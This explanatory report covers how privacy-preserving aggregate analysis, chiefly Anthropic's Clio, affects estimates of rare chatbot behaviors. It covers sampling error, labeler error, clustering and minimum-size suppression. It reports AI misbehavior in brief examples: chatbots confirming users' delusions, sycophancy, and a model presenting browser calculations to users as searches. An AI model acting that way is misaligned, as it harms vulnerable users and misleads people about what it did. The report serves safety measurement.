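# Privacy-preserving analysis of chatbot conversations and its cost to estimates of rare behaviors

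## What does it take to estimate the rate of a rare chatbot behavior?

Companies that run AI chatbots want to know how the chatbots behave in real use, but learning this requires analyzing private conversations. Some therefore rely on aggregate-only analysis, in which a language model reads the conversations and people see only descriptions of groups of conversations, with a count for each group. The best-documented system of this kind is Clio, which Anthropic, the developer of the chatbot Claude, introduced in December 2024. According to a later notice on the announcement page, Anthropic's *Clio* (2024), the system has been called Anthropic Insights since August 2026. Google's Urania is a similar system with a formal mathematical privacy guarantee.

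Analysts use such systems to measure ordinary activity, like coding, writing and schoolwork, and to estimate how often a chatbot does something harmful. The second use is harder when the harmful behavior is rare, because aggregate-only analysis protects individuals by hiding or blurring small groups, and the conversations that show a rare behavior form a small group. Rare behaviors are hard to count even without privacy protection.

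### Why the rates matter

Flattery, deception or the reinforcement of a user's delusions may occur once in thousands of conversations and still reach many people. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used Clio to rate 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week of December 2025 and found what they call severe reality distortion potential in 0.076% of them. The category covers replies that confirm delusional beliefs or supply fabricated information. In one group of these conversations, Claude treated coincidences and technical glitches as proof that a user was the target of organized persecution. They calculate that, at this rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 severe cases daily.

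A developer also needs rates to decide whether a new model is fit for release and whether a fix has worked. Tests before release are not enough. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, replays past conversations up to a user's message and has an unreleased model write the next reply. For most behaviors, the forecasts were fairly close to the rates OpenAI later measured. An exception was "calculator hacking", in which a model uses the web browser as a calculator but presents the step to the user as a search. The forecast for GPT-5.4 was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the rate measured after release was 35.2, an error that only a count from real use could expose.

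### Prevalence, labelers and their two kinds of error

Suppose a company wants to know how often its chatbot agrees with a user's delusion. It randomly samples, say, 100,000 conversations from a month's traffic. The prevalence of the behavior is the share of conversations in which it occurs, so if 100 of them contain it, the prevalence in the sample is 0.1%.

The company does not know that number. It has an automated labeler, a model or classifier that decides whether the behavior is present in each conversation. Suppose the labeler flags 80 of the 100 true cases and 50 of the 99,900 conversations without the behavior. Its detection rate, the share of true cases that it flags, is 80%. (OpenAI and much of the technical literature call this recall.) Its false positive rate, the share of conversations without the behavior that it flags, is about 0.05%. The company sees 130 flags and, if it takes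 them at face value, reports a prevalence of 0.13%. The 20 missed cases partly offset the 50 false positives, but the company can't tell this from the total alone. The rarer the behavior, the larger the share of flags that are false positives.

Prevalence also depends on what the company counts. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that 0.07% of users active in a given week, but only 0.01% of messages, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. These figures measure the condition of users rather than the conduct of the chatbot, so a conversation in which ChatGPT responded well to a person in crisis counts toward the 0.07% just as a bad one does. Sharma and colleagues instead rated how Claude's replies might affect a user's beliefs, so their 0.076% measures something different from OpenAI's 0.07%.

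The choice of labeler can also change the estimate. In *ShareChat* (2025), a collection of publicly shared conversations from five chatbot platforms, the estimated share of conversations with toxic chatbot replies ranged from 3.0% to 5.8% depending on the detection method. That is nearly a factor of two, even though the behavior is not rare.

### The error that no privacy rule causes

Even with a perfect labeler, the estimated rate would have sampling error. Suppose a company samples 250,000 conversations, finds five cases and reports a rate of 1 in 50,000. Another random sample of the same size from the same traffic might have contained two cases, or nine.

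If each conversation independently has a small probability p of containing the behavior, the number of cases in a sample of n conversations very nearly follows a Poisson distribution with mean λ = np. The probability of finding exactly k cases is then e^(−λ) λ^k / k!. For five cases in 250,000 conversations, the exact 95% interval for λ runs from about 1.6, where five or more cases would turn up only 2.5% of the time, to about 11.7, where five or fewer would turn up only 2.5% of the time. Dividing by 250,000 gives a rate between roughly 1 in 154,000 and 1 in 21,000, so the true rate could be a third of the reported one or more than double it.

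*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) uses the Clopper-Pearson interval, the version of this interval calculated directly from the binomial distribution. The two intervals are practically the same for counts this small in samples this large.

A larger sample narrows the interval, but slowly, because the precision depends on the number of cases found and hardly at all on the number of conversations searched. For a behavior that occurs once in 50,000 conversations:

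| Conversations sampled | Cases found | 95% interval for the expected count | 95% interval for the rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250,000 | 5 | 1.6 to 11.7 | 1 in 154,000 to 1 in 21,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 20 | 12.2 to 30.9 | 1 in 82,000 to 1 in 32,000 |
| 5,000,000 | 100 | 81.4 to 121.6 | 1 in 61,000 to 1 in 41,000 |

It takes about a hundred cases, and so five million conversations, to pin the rate down to within roughly 20% either way.

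Comparisons between models are even less certain. If one model produces five cases in 250,000 conversations and the next produces ten in another 250,000, the measured rate has doubled. But if the two models behave identically, chance alone would split fifteen cases at least that unevenly about 30% of the time. A company needs far more data to learn whether an update made a rare behavior more common than to learn whether the behavior exists.

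A sample with no cases still puts an upper limit on the likely rate. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, used samples of about 100,000 conversations, where one case corresponds to a rate of 0.001%. They note that the true rate must be about 0.003% for a sample of that size to have a 95% chance of containing at least one case. This follows from the Poisson distribution, where the chance of seeing no cases is e^(−λ) and λ is the expected number of cases. That chance falls to 5% when λ is about 3. By the same reasoning, a company that finds no cases in 250,000 conversations can rule out rates above about 1 in 83,000 with 95% confidence, but it can't conclude that the behavior never happens.

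According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the company's replay method cannot be expected to measure behaviors rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages, and a failure that happens once in ten million conversations is unlikely to show up in a run of a million. By the Poisson formula, the chance of catching at least one such failure in that run is about 10%.

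For somewhat more common behaviors, sampling error is no longer the main concern. Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that a distortion had taken hold, such as a user acting on a false belief that Claude had endorsed. They found such signs in 0.048% of conversations, or about 700 in a sample of 1.5 million. The 95% interval runs from 0.045% to 0.052%, a margin of only about 7% on either side, but it covers only sampling error. Before the main labeling, the team ran a cheaper screening model, which kept almost 90% of the relevant conversations in their validation test. Losing a tenth of the relevant conversations at that step would lower the estimate by more than the 7% margin.

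The Poisson calculation treats conversations as independent, but one person with a delusion may open ten conversations about it in a week. Those ten cases provide less information about the general rate than ten cases from ten different people, so the interval should be wider than the formula gives. The calculation also describes only the traffic that was sampled. Williams and colleagues excluded temporary chats, business accounts, conversations with attached files and users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models, and they caution that their rates best represent the remaining traffic. People may well hold their most sensitive conversations in the modes that such filters remove, and a larger sample would not correct for that.

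### Why staff do not simply read the conversations

The obvious way to check a labeler is to have a person read what it flagged. In *Clio*, Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) give three reasons why Anthropic looked for another way: users share sensitive personal and business information, there are too many conversations for people to review, and the work is repetitive and can expose reviewers to distressing material.

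Evidence for the first reason comes from conversations that users made public through sharing links. *Chatbot Confessions* (Mollaeefar, Van Landuyt and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 100,342 shared conversations from ChatGPT, Google Gemini and Microsoft Copilot and found private data in 8,131 of them, or 8.1%. Location accounted for the largest share of the disclosures, followed by profile details such as names. Health and financial information each made up around 4%. The study rated about three quarters of the disclosures low-risk. It treats 8.1% as a lower bound, since people presumably share only conversations they are comfortable making public. It also left out religion, political opinion and sexual orientation, which are hard to identify reliably in conversations. An automated labeler with 77.5% accuracy against expert annotators produced the 8.1% figure, so the exact number is less reliable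 than the general finding.

The number of conversations makes it impractical to search for rare cases by hand. To find a hundred cases of a behavior that occurs once in 50,000 conversations, reviewers would have to read about five million conversations. At one minute each, that is more than 83,000 hours, or about 42 years of full-time work for one person.

One reviewer could read the 130 flagged conversations in the example above in a day or two, but privacy and the strain on the reader stand in the way. A labeler built to find reinforced delusions or suicidal intent selects the exchanges that users would least want a stranger to see and that a reviewer would find hardest to read. Company policy bars people from reading them, but companies make exceptions. Anthropic lets a limited group of safety staff trace a suspicious cluster (a group of conversations with similar model-written summaries)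 to the individual accounts behind it when they suspect a breach of its rules. Its researchers, who produce the published rates, ordinarily see only the clusters.

### Where a rare case can go missing

When a model reads the conversations, the count can lose a rare case or gain a false one at four points.

- Sampling: the case never enters the sample, because the random draw missed it or because the company excluded that kind of traffic.
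- Labeling: the labeler overlooks a true case or flags a harmless conversation, and the mistake is easy to make when, as OpenAI has observed of signs of self-harm, the signals are subtle, spread over many messages or buried in ordinary talk.
- Grouping: a system such as Clio sorts conversations by the similarity of their summaries, so a handful of reinforced delusions may end up inside a large cluster about spirituality or relationship advice, whose description never mentions them.
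- Release: the system withholds a group that falls below its minimum size, or it adds random noise to the count to satisfy differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much one person's data can change a published result.

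## How does Clio turn private conversations into counts?

Suppose a tenant asks Claude to help her write a complaint to her landlord about the heating. About halfway through the 30-reply conversation, she says that the hallway light flickers in a code that tells the neighbors when she comes home. Claude answers that the pattern does look deliberate and adds a paragraph about it to the letter. Claude has confirmed what is probably a delusion, which is the kind of fault that Sharma and colleagues counted.

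Clio, as Tamkin and colleagues designed it in 2024, would process the tenant's conversation in several steps before any researcher at Anthropic saw a number. Because Clio produces free text, they judged formal guarantees such as differential privacy hard to apply and relied on four safeguards instead. A model summarizes each conversation and leaves out personal details. Clio discards small clusters. A model then describes the remaining clusters, again leaving out personal details, and a final automated check removes any description that could still identify someone. The tenant's case can disappear at these safeguards or at the ordinary steps between them.

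### Sampling and summarizing

Clio starts with a random sample of conversations from consumer accounts. The results published in 2024 cover the Free and Pro plans and leave out business customers, so a tenant who wrote from her employer's account would not appear in them.

Tamkin and colleagues sampled conversations in two ways. To survey what people do with Claude, they drew a million conversations with equal probability and gave Clio the full transcripts. To compare languages, they drew individual replies by Claude and kept the conversation leading up to each one. If they drew several replies from one conversation, they kept only the latest. Sampling replies gives long conversations more weight. As long as the sample is a small part of the traffic, a 30-reply conversation is about 30 times as likely to be included as a single question and answer. But Clio receives the transcript only up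 to the sampled reply. If Claude endorses the tenant's belief in reply 15 and only reply 10 is drawn, her conversation enters the sample without the endorsement.

The two methods can produce quite different rates. Suppose that 900 conversations have two replies each and 100 have thirty, and that Claude confirms a delusion in reply 15 of two of the long ones. Sampling conversations directly gives 0.2% on average, which is the true prevalence. Sampling replies gives about 0.67%, more than three times as much, because 32 of the 4,800 replies come at or after the point where Claude confirms the delusion (16 in each of the two conversations). A company might have good reasons to give long conversations more weight, but only the direct method estimates the share of conversations in which something happens.

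An analyst can also narrow the sample before the main analysis. A model answers a yes-or-no question about each conversation, and Clio keeps only the conversations where the answer is yes. Before the 2024 US elections, the question was whether a conversation related to American politics or voting, even loosely. A similar filter for mental health might well discard the tenant's conversation because it looks like a housing matter.

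A model or program then answers a set of questions, which Anthropic calls facets, about every conversation in a sample. A program can count the messages, for example. For questions that require reading the conversation, the 2024 version used Claude 3 Haiku, a small and cheap model, which answered in at most two sentences and left out personal information and all proper nouns. One standard facet is "What is the user's overall request for the assistant?" For the tenant, the answer would be something like "to draft a complaint letter to a landlord about heating problems."

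That summary is accurate and private, but it omits Claude's fault because the facet covers only what the user wanted. Later steps can't recover it, because Clio groups conversations by their summaries alone. An analyst who wants to find such cases has to ask about the chatbot's conduct, such as whether and how it confirmed an implausible belief. Even then, a two-sentence summary has little room for one remark from a long exchange. When Tamkin and colleagues checked 200 summaries by hand, the main failure they found was that summaries of long conversations with several topics left out some of the user's requests, although the model tended to keep the more harmful ones.

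### Grouping and naming

Suppose the analyst did ask about conduct, and the summary mentions that the assistant agreed a light might be a signal. Clio converts each summary into an embedding, a list of 768 numbers, using a public model that places sentences with similar meanings close together. It then sorts the embeddings with k-means, a standard algorithm that divides points into k groups. The algorithm starts with k centers, assigns every summary to the nearest one, moves each center to the average of its summaries, and repeats until the groups settle. In doing so it tries to make this total as small as possible:

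Σ (distance from each summary to the center of its group)²

This rule works against rare cases. A center placed on five unusual summaries shortens the distance for only those five, while a center placed inside a large, loose theme shortens it slightly for thousands. Five summaries therefore get their own group only if they are very unlike everything else. K-means also assigns every summary to its nearest center, with no separate category for outliers, so the tenant's summary would probably be grouped with landlord disputes.

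The coarseness of the groups depends on k, which Tamkin and colleagues adjust to the sample size. They keep it secret because someone running many coordinated accounts could use it to estimate how much activity would escape notice as a distinct cluster. Their cost estimate uses the example of 100,000 conversations sorted into 1,000 clusters of 100. At the 0.076% rate that Sharma and colleagues found for severe reality distortion, that sample would contain 76 cases, too few to fill an average cluster even if every summary described the behavior in the same words. A behavior that occurs once in 50,000 conversations would appear twice. Clusters can be larger in practice. *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale* (Shao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a Stanford study of how people work with Claude, grouped users' requests from 249,834 conversations into 185 clusters, an average of about 1,350 conversations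 each.

If a few reinforced delusions did form their own cluster, it would still have to meet Clio's minimums for both conversations and distinct accounts. A cluster made up of only the tenant's chats would fail the account minimum, however many chats there were. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026), the system also merges some clusters that are too small to release, so some published clusters combine distinct activities. Merging keeps the tenant's chats in the total, but under a description that may have little to do with them.

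For each surviving cluster, a larger model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, wrote a two-sentence description and a title of at most ten words. It worked from 50 randomly chosen summaries in the cluster and, for contrast, 50 from just outside it. In a cluster of 1,350 conversations, the tenant's summary would have a less than 4% chance of being among the 50. If the cluster held five such summaries, the sample would include at least one of them about 17% of the time. The prompt also requires a title that reflects most of the summaries rather than one or two. "Draft complaint letters to landlords" would meet that requirement without indicating that one of the letters complains about a coded light.

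The automated privacy check then has Claude rate each cluster's title and description from 1 to 5. Text that could identify a person or a specific organization scores 1 or 2, and Clio removes the cluster. The rating does not depend on how sensitive the subject is. Among the examples in the prompt, a description of a user's severe suicidal thoughts gets a 5, while a request for help with the website of a named bubble-tea shop gets a 2. A cluster about chatbots confirming that users are under surveillance should therefore pass, but the check is most likely to remove topics that are rare because they are local, such as the tenants of one named housing association.

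A list of a thousand clusters is too long to browse, so Clio arranges them in a hierarchy. It groups similar clusters into neighborhoods of about 40, and Claude proposes broader headings for each neighborhood. Claude then removes duplicate headings, assigns every cluster to exactly one heading and renames the headings to fit their contents. Clio repeats this process until only a few top-level headings remain, ten in the cost illustration. At the top level, the tenant's conversation might count toward legal and financial guidance. A cluster that did describe the fault could end up under the same heading, and a reader who saw only the top-level table would miss it. Tamkin and colleagues countered this slightly by telling the model to prefer headings that clearly describe harmful behavior.

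### Open-ended clusters and fixed-choice tallies

Clio uses embedding, k-means and model-written titles only for facets with open-ended answers. When a facet has numeric answers or a fixed set of options, the system adds up the answers without clustering them, so a conversation can't be absorbed into a larger theme. For example, if the analyst asks whether the assistant confirmed a belief that appears delusional, and offers "yes," "no" and "unclear," the tenant's conversation adds one to "yes," provided the model judges it correctly.

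A fixed-choice tally can therefore measure rates far too low for clustering to detect. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports that about 0.002% of requests in an analysis of 250,000 conversations broke the company's election rules. That is about five conversations if the percentage refers to the whole sample. K-means would be unlikely to give so few conversations their own cluster, so the figure more plausibly comes from a direct question about each conversation.

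Anthropic withholds the count for any category with fewer than a minimum number of users, although a reader can sometimes work out the missing count by subtracting the other categories' counts from the total.

A tally can count only what someone has already thought to look for. Tamkin and colleagues built Clio largely to find patterns that nobody had anticipated, which open-ended clusters can reveal. In one case, Clio revealed a large group of conversations from many accounts that all asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke the rules, but the accounts turned out to be working together to abuse the service. That discovery came from a separate version of Clio that has no minimum cluster sizes. Anthropic's *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?* explains that the company uses this version to improve its safety measures. The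 cluster was also large, and a handful of similar conversations would have been much harder to spot.

Fixed choices cause errors when none of them fits. Anthropic warns in its 2026 guidance for outside researchers that Claude will make a judgment about every conversation if the question requires one. If asked about users' attitudes toward running, it might infer from a request for book recommendations that the user prefers to sit still. If asked to identify a problem in each conversation, it will find one even where nothing went wrong. These false positives distort the counts of rare behaviors most. Anthropic recommends offering an answer such as "nothing notable" or filtering the conversations first.

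Shao and colleagues measured in two ways how serious the consequences of people's tasks were. Their classifier could answer "not applicable," and did so for 34% of conversations. It rated 12% of the rest as high-stakes, which is about 7.9% of the whole sample. This agrees with a separate yes-or-no filter, which picked out 7.8% of all conversations as high-stakes. A reader who took the 12% for a share of all conversations would overstate the prevalence by about half.

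Anthropic recommends fixed-choice classifiers for estimating prevalence and reserves open-ended clusters for learning what a category contains. It gives several reasons to distrust cluster sizes. Two runs on the same data produce different clusters. Claude may describe the same behavior in different ways, which splits one topic across several clusters, while a single cluster can combine several small topics. The descriptions also tend to be too negative, so a title may label ordinary agreement with a user "uncritical sycophancy." Cluster sizes can therefore overstate a harm or hide it.

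Clio also assigns each conversation to only one cluster per facet, although Anthropic estimates that roughly 10% of Claude.ai conversations span several topics. In a sample of 250,000, the clusters would leave out at least one topic from about 25,000 conversations. The tenant's conversation can count as a housing dispute or a delusion, but not both. Separate tallies avoid this limit because each question gets its own answer.

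### What the reconstruction test measured

The main evidence that the whole pipeline produces accurate counts is a test on artificial conversations. Tamkin and colleagues wrote 20 broad categories of ordinary requests, such as financial planning and theological questions. A version of Claude trained without the usual refusals divided each category into narrower topics and wrote opening messages on them, varying the length, tone and language. Claude then continued each conversation as if with a real user. This produced 19,476 conversations in 15 languages, each with a known category. A second set of 19,488 conversations covered 18 concerning categories, including illegal drug manufacturing and dangerous do-it-yourself medical procedures.

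Clio summarized and clustered the conversations without knowing the categories. Claude then matched each cluster to the best-fitting category on the original list. In the ordinary set, 94% of conversations ended up in the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing, and accuracy stayed above 92% in every language. Accuracy fell to 84% in the concerning set. Tamkin and colleagues attribute the drop partly to Claude's evasiveness about such material and partly to overlap between categories, such as conspiracy theories and pseudoscientific health advice. The evasiveness probably also lowered the quality of the artificial conversations.

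These results support Clio's estimates for large topics but provide little evidence about rare ones. The categories averaged about 970 conversations in the ordinary set and 1,080 in the concerning set. If the ordinary set had included a twenty-first category with 15 conversations, or about 0.08%, misplacing all 15 would have lowered Clio's accuracy by less than a tenth of a percentage point. The categories also described what users asked for, so the test did not measure whether Clio can count things the chatbot does wrong.

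The matching step also made the task easier because it used a list of correct headings, which nobody supplies in a real run. When Tamkin and colleagues let Clio invent its own headings, most of the results were sensible, but Clio put a significant part of the questions about geopolitics under a heading about explaining complex topics and troubleshooting technology. If a heading can omit a topic with hundreds of conversations, it is unlikely to include a topic with five.

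Tamkin and colleagues themselves say that Clio is the wrong tool for finding rare events, even grave ones like an isolated case of extreme misuse. They expect clustering to work less well for rare, unusual topics, and they treat the output as leads that need further checking. They also caution that Clio cannot prove that a behavior is absent. A perfect labeler that found no cases in a random sample would put an upper limit on the behavior's rate, but the lack of a Clio cluster does not, because the sample may still contain dozens of cases in clusters with other titles.

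### What outside researchers received in 2026

Until 2026, Anthropic's own staff chose the questions. That year the company let three outside groups design studies with Anthropic Insights, each on about 250,000 conversations from April and May. The Social and Language Technologies Lab at Stanford studied how people divide work with Claude, which led to the paper by Shao and colleagues. The Human Information Processing Lab at Oxford studied how people feel during conversations and how this relates to Claude's behavior. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, used conversations from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, to estimate how much time such tools save.

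The groups wrote their facets and tested them on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. Anthropic's legal and privacy teams then reviewed the facets, and Anthropic ran them on its own servers. The researchers received no conversations. For each cluster, the Stanford group received a description, the number of conversations, and a breakdown of their scores on the other facets. Anthropic could ask for changes to protect privacy, safety or confidential information and to correct errors, but had no other control over the findings.

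The trial run on WildChat did not catch every badly worded question. WildChat contains more casual and creative conversations than Claude's traffic does, and some questions that worked well on WildChat produced misleading categories on Claude's traffic. Anthropic withheld one of Oxford's facets because it strongly suspected that a misphrased question had made the descriptions misleading. Anthropic says that its own researchers revise their questions many times over several weeks, but that repeating the privacy review for each revision would have made the outside studies impractical.

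Before handing over the results, Anthropic's staff read every cluster description by hand. They redacted or removed a small share of the open-ended clusters from each study:

| Group | Source of conversations | Clusters redacted or removed | Conversations in those clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford | Claude.ai | 1.9% | 4.28% |
| Oxford | Claude.ai | 3.33% (not counting the withheld facet) | 3.85% |
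| METR | Claude Code | 1.8% | 2.96% |

Anthropic says it shared most clusters that described misuse and withheld details mainly where a description showed how users had got around its safeguards. It told the researchers which clusters it had changed and why. Shao and colleagues describe the same step more broadly, as the removal of fewer than 5% of conversations for violating Anthropic's usage policies.

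This review makes sense because a published description of a successful trick would help others repeat it. But a successful trick also means that Claude's safeguards failed, so the altered and missing clusters are the most relevant ones to an outside researcher who wants to know how often that happens. They also hold far more conversations than many of the rare behaviors that companies try to measure. In the Stanford data, they make up 4.28% of the sample, or about 10,700 conversations, while the same sample would contain about 190 cases of severe reality distortion at a rate of 0.076%.

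## What does a minimum cluster size do to a rare category?

Even if an analyst asks the right question about Claude's conduct, and the model correctly counts the tenant's conversation as one in which Claude confirmed a delusion, researchers will not see that count unless enough other conversations show the same fault. Anthropic set a minimum category size to avoid accidentally revealing rare topics that might be specific to one person.

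The simplest rule sets a threshold, T. The company publishes the number of conversations in a category, X, if X is at least T and otherwise withholds it. Withholding the count is called suppression. How the rule affects reporting of a rare behavior depends on T, the sample size and the behavior's true rate.

### Which minimums companies use

Anthropic does not give the minimum cluster size it used in its 2026 studies with outside researchers, though it plans to raise that minimum. The clearest published figure comes from the first report in the Anthropic Economic Index, a series on how people use Claude for work. That report, *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?* by Handa, Tamkin and colleagues, used Clio to match a million conversations from December 2024 to a US Department of Labor database of about 20,000 work tasks. It left out any task with fewer than 15 conversations or fewer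 than five accounts.

Other minimums apply to whole populations rather than to behaviors. According to Anthropic's *Data Documentation* for a later Economic Index report, a country needed at least 200 conversations to be included in the processed dataset, and a region within a country needed at least 100. At the rate Sharma and colleagues found, a country with 200 conversations would have an average of 0.15 cases of severe reality distortion.

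The calculations below use T = 15, the minimum from one real dataset, as an illustration. The minimum behind any given rate of harmful behavior may be different. For example, Anthropic's election figure of 0.002% may rest on only about five conversations. If so, either the analysis used a lower minimum or the company got the number some other way.

### How often a rare category appears

Take a sample of 250,000 conversations and a behavior that occurs in 1 of every 25,000. The expected number of cases, λ, is 10, but the actual number varies from sample to sample. The category appears in the results only if the sample happens to contain at least 15 cases, and the Poisson distribution gives the probability:

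P(X ≥ T) = 1 − Σ e^(−λ) λ^k / k!, summed over k from 0 to T − 1

For λ = 10 and T = 15, the category has about an 8% chance of being reported. In the other 92% of samples, readers don't see it, even though the behavior is almost certainly there, since the chance that a sample contains no cases is about 1 in 22,000.

The 8% of samples that pass are the ones in which chance pushed the count up. Their average count is λ × P(X ≥ T − 1) / P(X ≥ T), which is about 16. A reader would calculate a rate of about 1 in 15,400 and overstate the true one by some 60%. The distortion is worse for rarer behaviors and fades quickly for more common ones:

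| True rate | Expected cases in 250,000 | Chance that the category appears | Average count when it appears | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 50,000 | 5 | 0.02% | 15.4 | 209% |
| 1 in 25,000 | 10 | 8% | 16.2 | 62% |
| 1 in 16,700 | 15 | 53% | 17.9 | 19% |
| 1 in 12,500 | 20 | 90% | 20.9 | 4% |
| 1 in 11,400 | 21.9 | 95% | 22.4 | 2% |

A behavior whose expected count equals the minimum has about an even chance of being published. For a 95% chance, its expected count has to be about 22.

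A minimum cluster size can also cause false alarms when measurements are repeated. Suppose the company draws a fresh sample every month for a year while the true rate stays at 1 in 25,000. The category has about a 65% chance of appearing at least once. If it does, readers would typically see about 16 cases in one month and blanks for the other eleven, which they could easily mistake for an outbreak.

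A minimum cluster size also makes it harder to compare models. If an update doubles the expected count from 10 to 20, there is an 82% chance that the company publishes a number for the new model but none for the old one. Readers then learn only that the count went from below 15 to about 20, which could mean hardly any change.

A larger sample helps because the expected count grows while the minimum stays the same. The next table shows how rare a behavior can be and still have a 95% chance of appearing, for several minimums and sample sizes.

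| Minimum (T) | Expected cases needed | Sample of 250,000 | Sample of 1 million | Sample of 5 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 9.2 | 1 in 27,300 | 1 in 109,000 | 1 in 546,000 |
| 15 | 21.9 | 1 in 11,400 | 1 in 45,700 | 1 in 228,000 |
| 50 | 62.2 | 1 in 4,000 | 1 in 16,100 | 1 in 80,400 |
| 100 | 117 | 1 in 2,100 | 1 in 8,500 | 1 in 42,700 |

Sharma and colleagues rated 1.5 million conversations, and their 0.076% corresponds to about 1,140 cases. None of these minimums would have hidden that total.

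All of this assumes a perfect labeler, but in practice the minimum applies to every conversation the labeler flags, including those it flags by mistake. With a false positive rate of 0.05%, a sample of 250,000 conversations would produce about 125 false flags, so a behavior that never occurs could clear a minimum of 100 and be published.

### Counts that run high and totals that run low

Suppose a company tracks 100 faults, each with 10 expected cases in the sample, or about 1,000 cases in all. Around eight of the faults clear the minimum, with about 16 cases each, so the published table adds up to roughly 135 cases. That total is 86% too low, and a reader who used it to estimate how often the chatbot goes wrong would miss most of the problem. Each published count is also about 60% too high for its own category, so treating any single row as typical would overestimate how common a given fault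 is.

Handa and colleagues mention that their minimum also reduces statistical noise. It removes the least certain numbers, but a count that barely passes is still imprecise. The 95% interval for a count of 15 runs from about 8.4 to 24.7. Dropping the smaller counts also makes the remaining ones too high on average.

A reader can partly correct for this. If the reader noticed a category only because it passed the minimum, the best estimate of the expected count behind a published 16 is about 9, because with an expected count of 9, the samples that pass the minimum average 16. This correction does not suit a category the reader had already decided to follow. For that category, samples with no published count are also data, and the reader should combine them with the published counts.

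The minimum also affects findings about how many kinds of task or harm occur. Handa and colleagues report that about 36% of occupations use AI for at least a quarter of their tasks, where a task counts as in use only if it meets both minimums. A task that accounts for 1 in 100,000 conversations would have 10 expected cases in their sample of a million and would usually count as unused. In a sample of four million it would have 40 and would almost always count as used. The share of tasks with AI use would therefore rise with the size of the sample even if nobody's behavior changed. A company's list of the kinds of harm it has observed would grow with the sample in the same way.

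Fewer than a fifth of the roughly 20,000 tasks appeared in the results. If each of the 16,000 or so missing tasks had 14 conversations, just below the minimum, they would add up to about 224,000, more than a fifth of the sample. The real total is surely much smaller, since many of the tasks are physical work that people don't use a chatbot for. But readers cannot determine from the minimum alone whether the number of hidden conversations is trivial or large.

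### What a blank means

When a company withholds a category under a minimum cluster size of T = 15, the sample contains between 0 and 14 cases of it, or between 1 and 14 if the company prints true zeros. In a sample of 250,000, that is at most 0.0056%.

The underlying rate is less certain because the count varies from sample to sample. An expected count of 21.9 produces 14 or fewer cases only 5% of the time, so a reader who sees a blank can rule out rates above about 1 in 11,400 with 95% confidence, but cannot set a lower limit. A published zero would have ruled out rates above about 1 in 83,000, so reading a blank as a zero sets the upper limit at about one-seventh of what the data support.

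Even this weak limit holds only if the category was one of the answers to a fixed-choice question, because a missing open-ended cluster sets no limit.

One way Anthropic's own analysts have handled such gaps is to count them as zero. *The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, McCrory and colleagues, 2025) sorted conversations into five patterns of working with Claude. Two count as automation, in which the user hands over the task, and three as augmentation, in which the user and Claude work on it together. For each task, the report plotted the share of automation against the share of augmentation, entering 0% for any pattern whose share was hidden by privacy rules. By this method, automation was more common than augmentation in about 98% of tasks among business customers who use Claude through its programming interface, compared with 47% on Claude.ai.

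Entering zeros for groups below the minimum can make the less common category look more common in a small task. Suppose a task has 50 conversations, with 20 automated in a single pattern and 30 split evenly among the three augmentation patterns. With a minimum of 15, all three groups of ten disappear. The plot would show 40% automation and 0% augmentation, although augmentation was more common. Augmentation is more prone to this error because it is split among more patterns. The error is unlikely to explain the whole contrast, since 77% of all the business transcripts showed automation, but it could well have inflated the 98%.

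Later in the same report, Appel and colleagues estimated how the cost of a task relates to how often businesses use Claude for it. They wanted to hold the working patterns constant, but some of those shares were missing. This time they added a marker for each missing share, so that the statistical model could estimate a separate average for those tasks instead of treating the missing shares as true zeros. This method works when the hidden number is a background variable, but it doesn't help a reader who wants to know the hidden rate itself.

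Public health statistics have long had the same problem. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention withholds death counts below ten for states and counties in its WONDER database, and labels a death rate unreliable if it is based on fewer than 20 deaths. Some researchers leave the suppressed counties out, which tends to remove small rural populations from the analysis. Some enter one fixed number, such as five, for every missing count. Others pool several years until the count is high enough to publish, or fit a model that estimates each missing count, from zero to nine, using data from similar counties.

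Pooling monthly counts would work well for chatbots, but it would make a sudden change within the quarter harder to see. A behavior with 10 expected cases a month has 30 a quarter, and a quarterly count would meet a minimum of 15 about 99.9% of the time. The company would have to pool the counts before applying the minimum, because outsiders cannot add up monthly counts they never received.

### Splitting and merging

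The minimum applies to each category separately, so its effect depends on how the system draws the categories. Suppose a sample contains 40 conversations in which Claude confirmed a delusion. A yes-or-no question about that behavior puts all 40 in one category, well above a minimum of 15. Open-ended clustering might divide them by subject into surveillance, secret messages, divine missions and miracle cures, with ten in each. All four clusters would then be below the minimum, and none of the 40 cases would appear in the results.

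The clusters could also be uneven. If they had 16, 14 and 10 cases, only the largest would meet the minimum size, and readers would see 40% of the total. Two runs on the same data produce different clusters, so the fault might also appear in one run and not in the next.

Handa and colleagues provide some evidence that estimates for small categories depend on the method used. They matched conversations to work tasks in two ways, with the same minimums for both. One method classified each conversation directly, and the other classified clusters formed by Clio. The correlation between the two sets of results was at least 0.95 for broad occupational categories, but fell to as low as 0.70 for individual occupations and 0.47 for individual tasks. Handa and colleagues attribute the weak agreement mainly to overlap among the tasks, many of which have nearly identical descriptions. Suppression probably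 contributed as well, because a task near the minimum could meet it under one method but not the other.

Breaking down a total has the same effect as splitting a cluster, because Anthropic also suppresses small intersections, such as conversations on a certain topic that show a certain fault. At a rate of 0.076%, a sample of 250,000 conversations contains about 190 cases of severe reality distortion, which is enough to publish. Divided among 185 topics, however, they average about one case per topic. A topic would need almost 20,000 conversations to have 15 expected cases at that rate.

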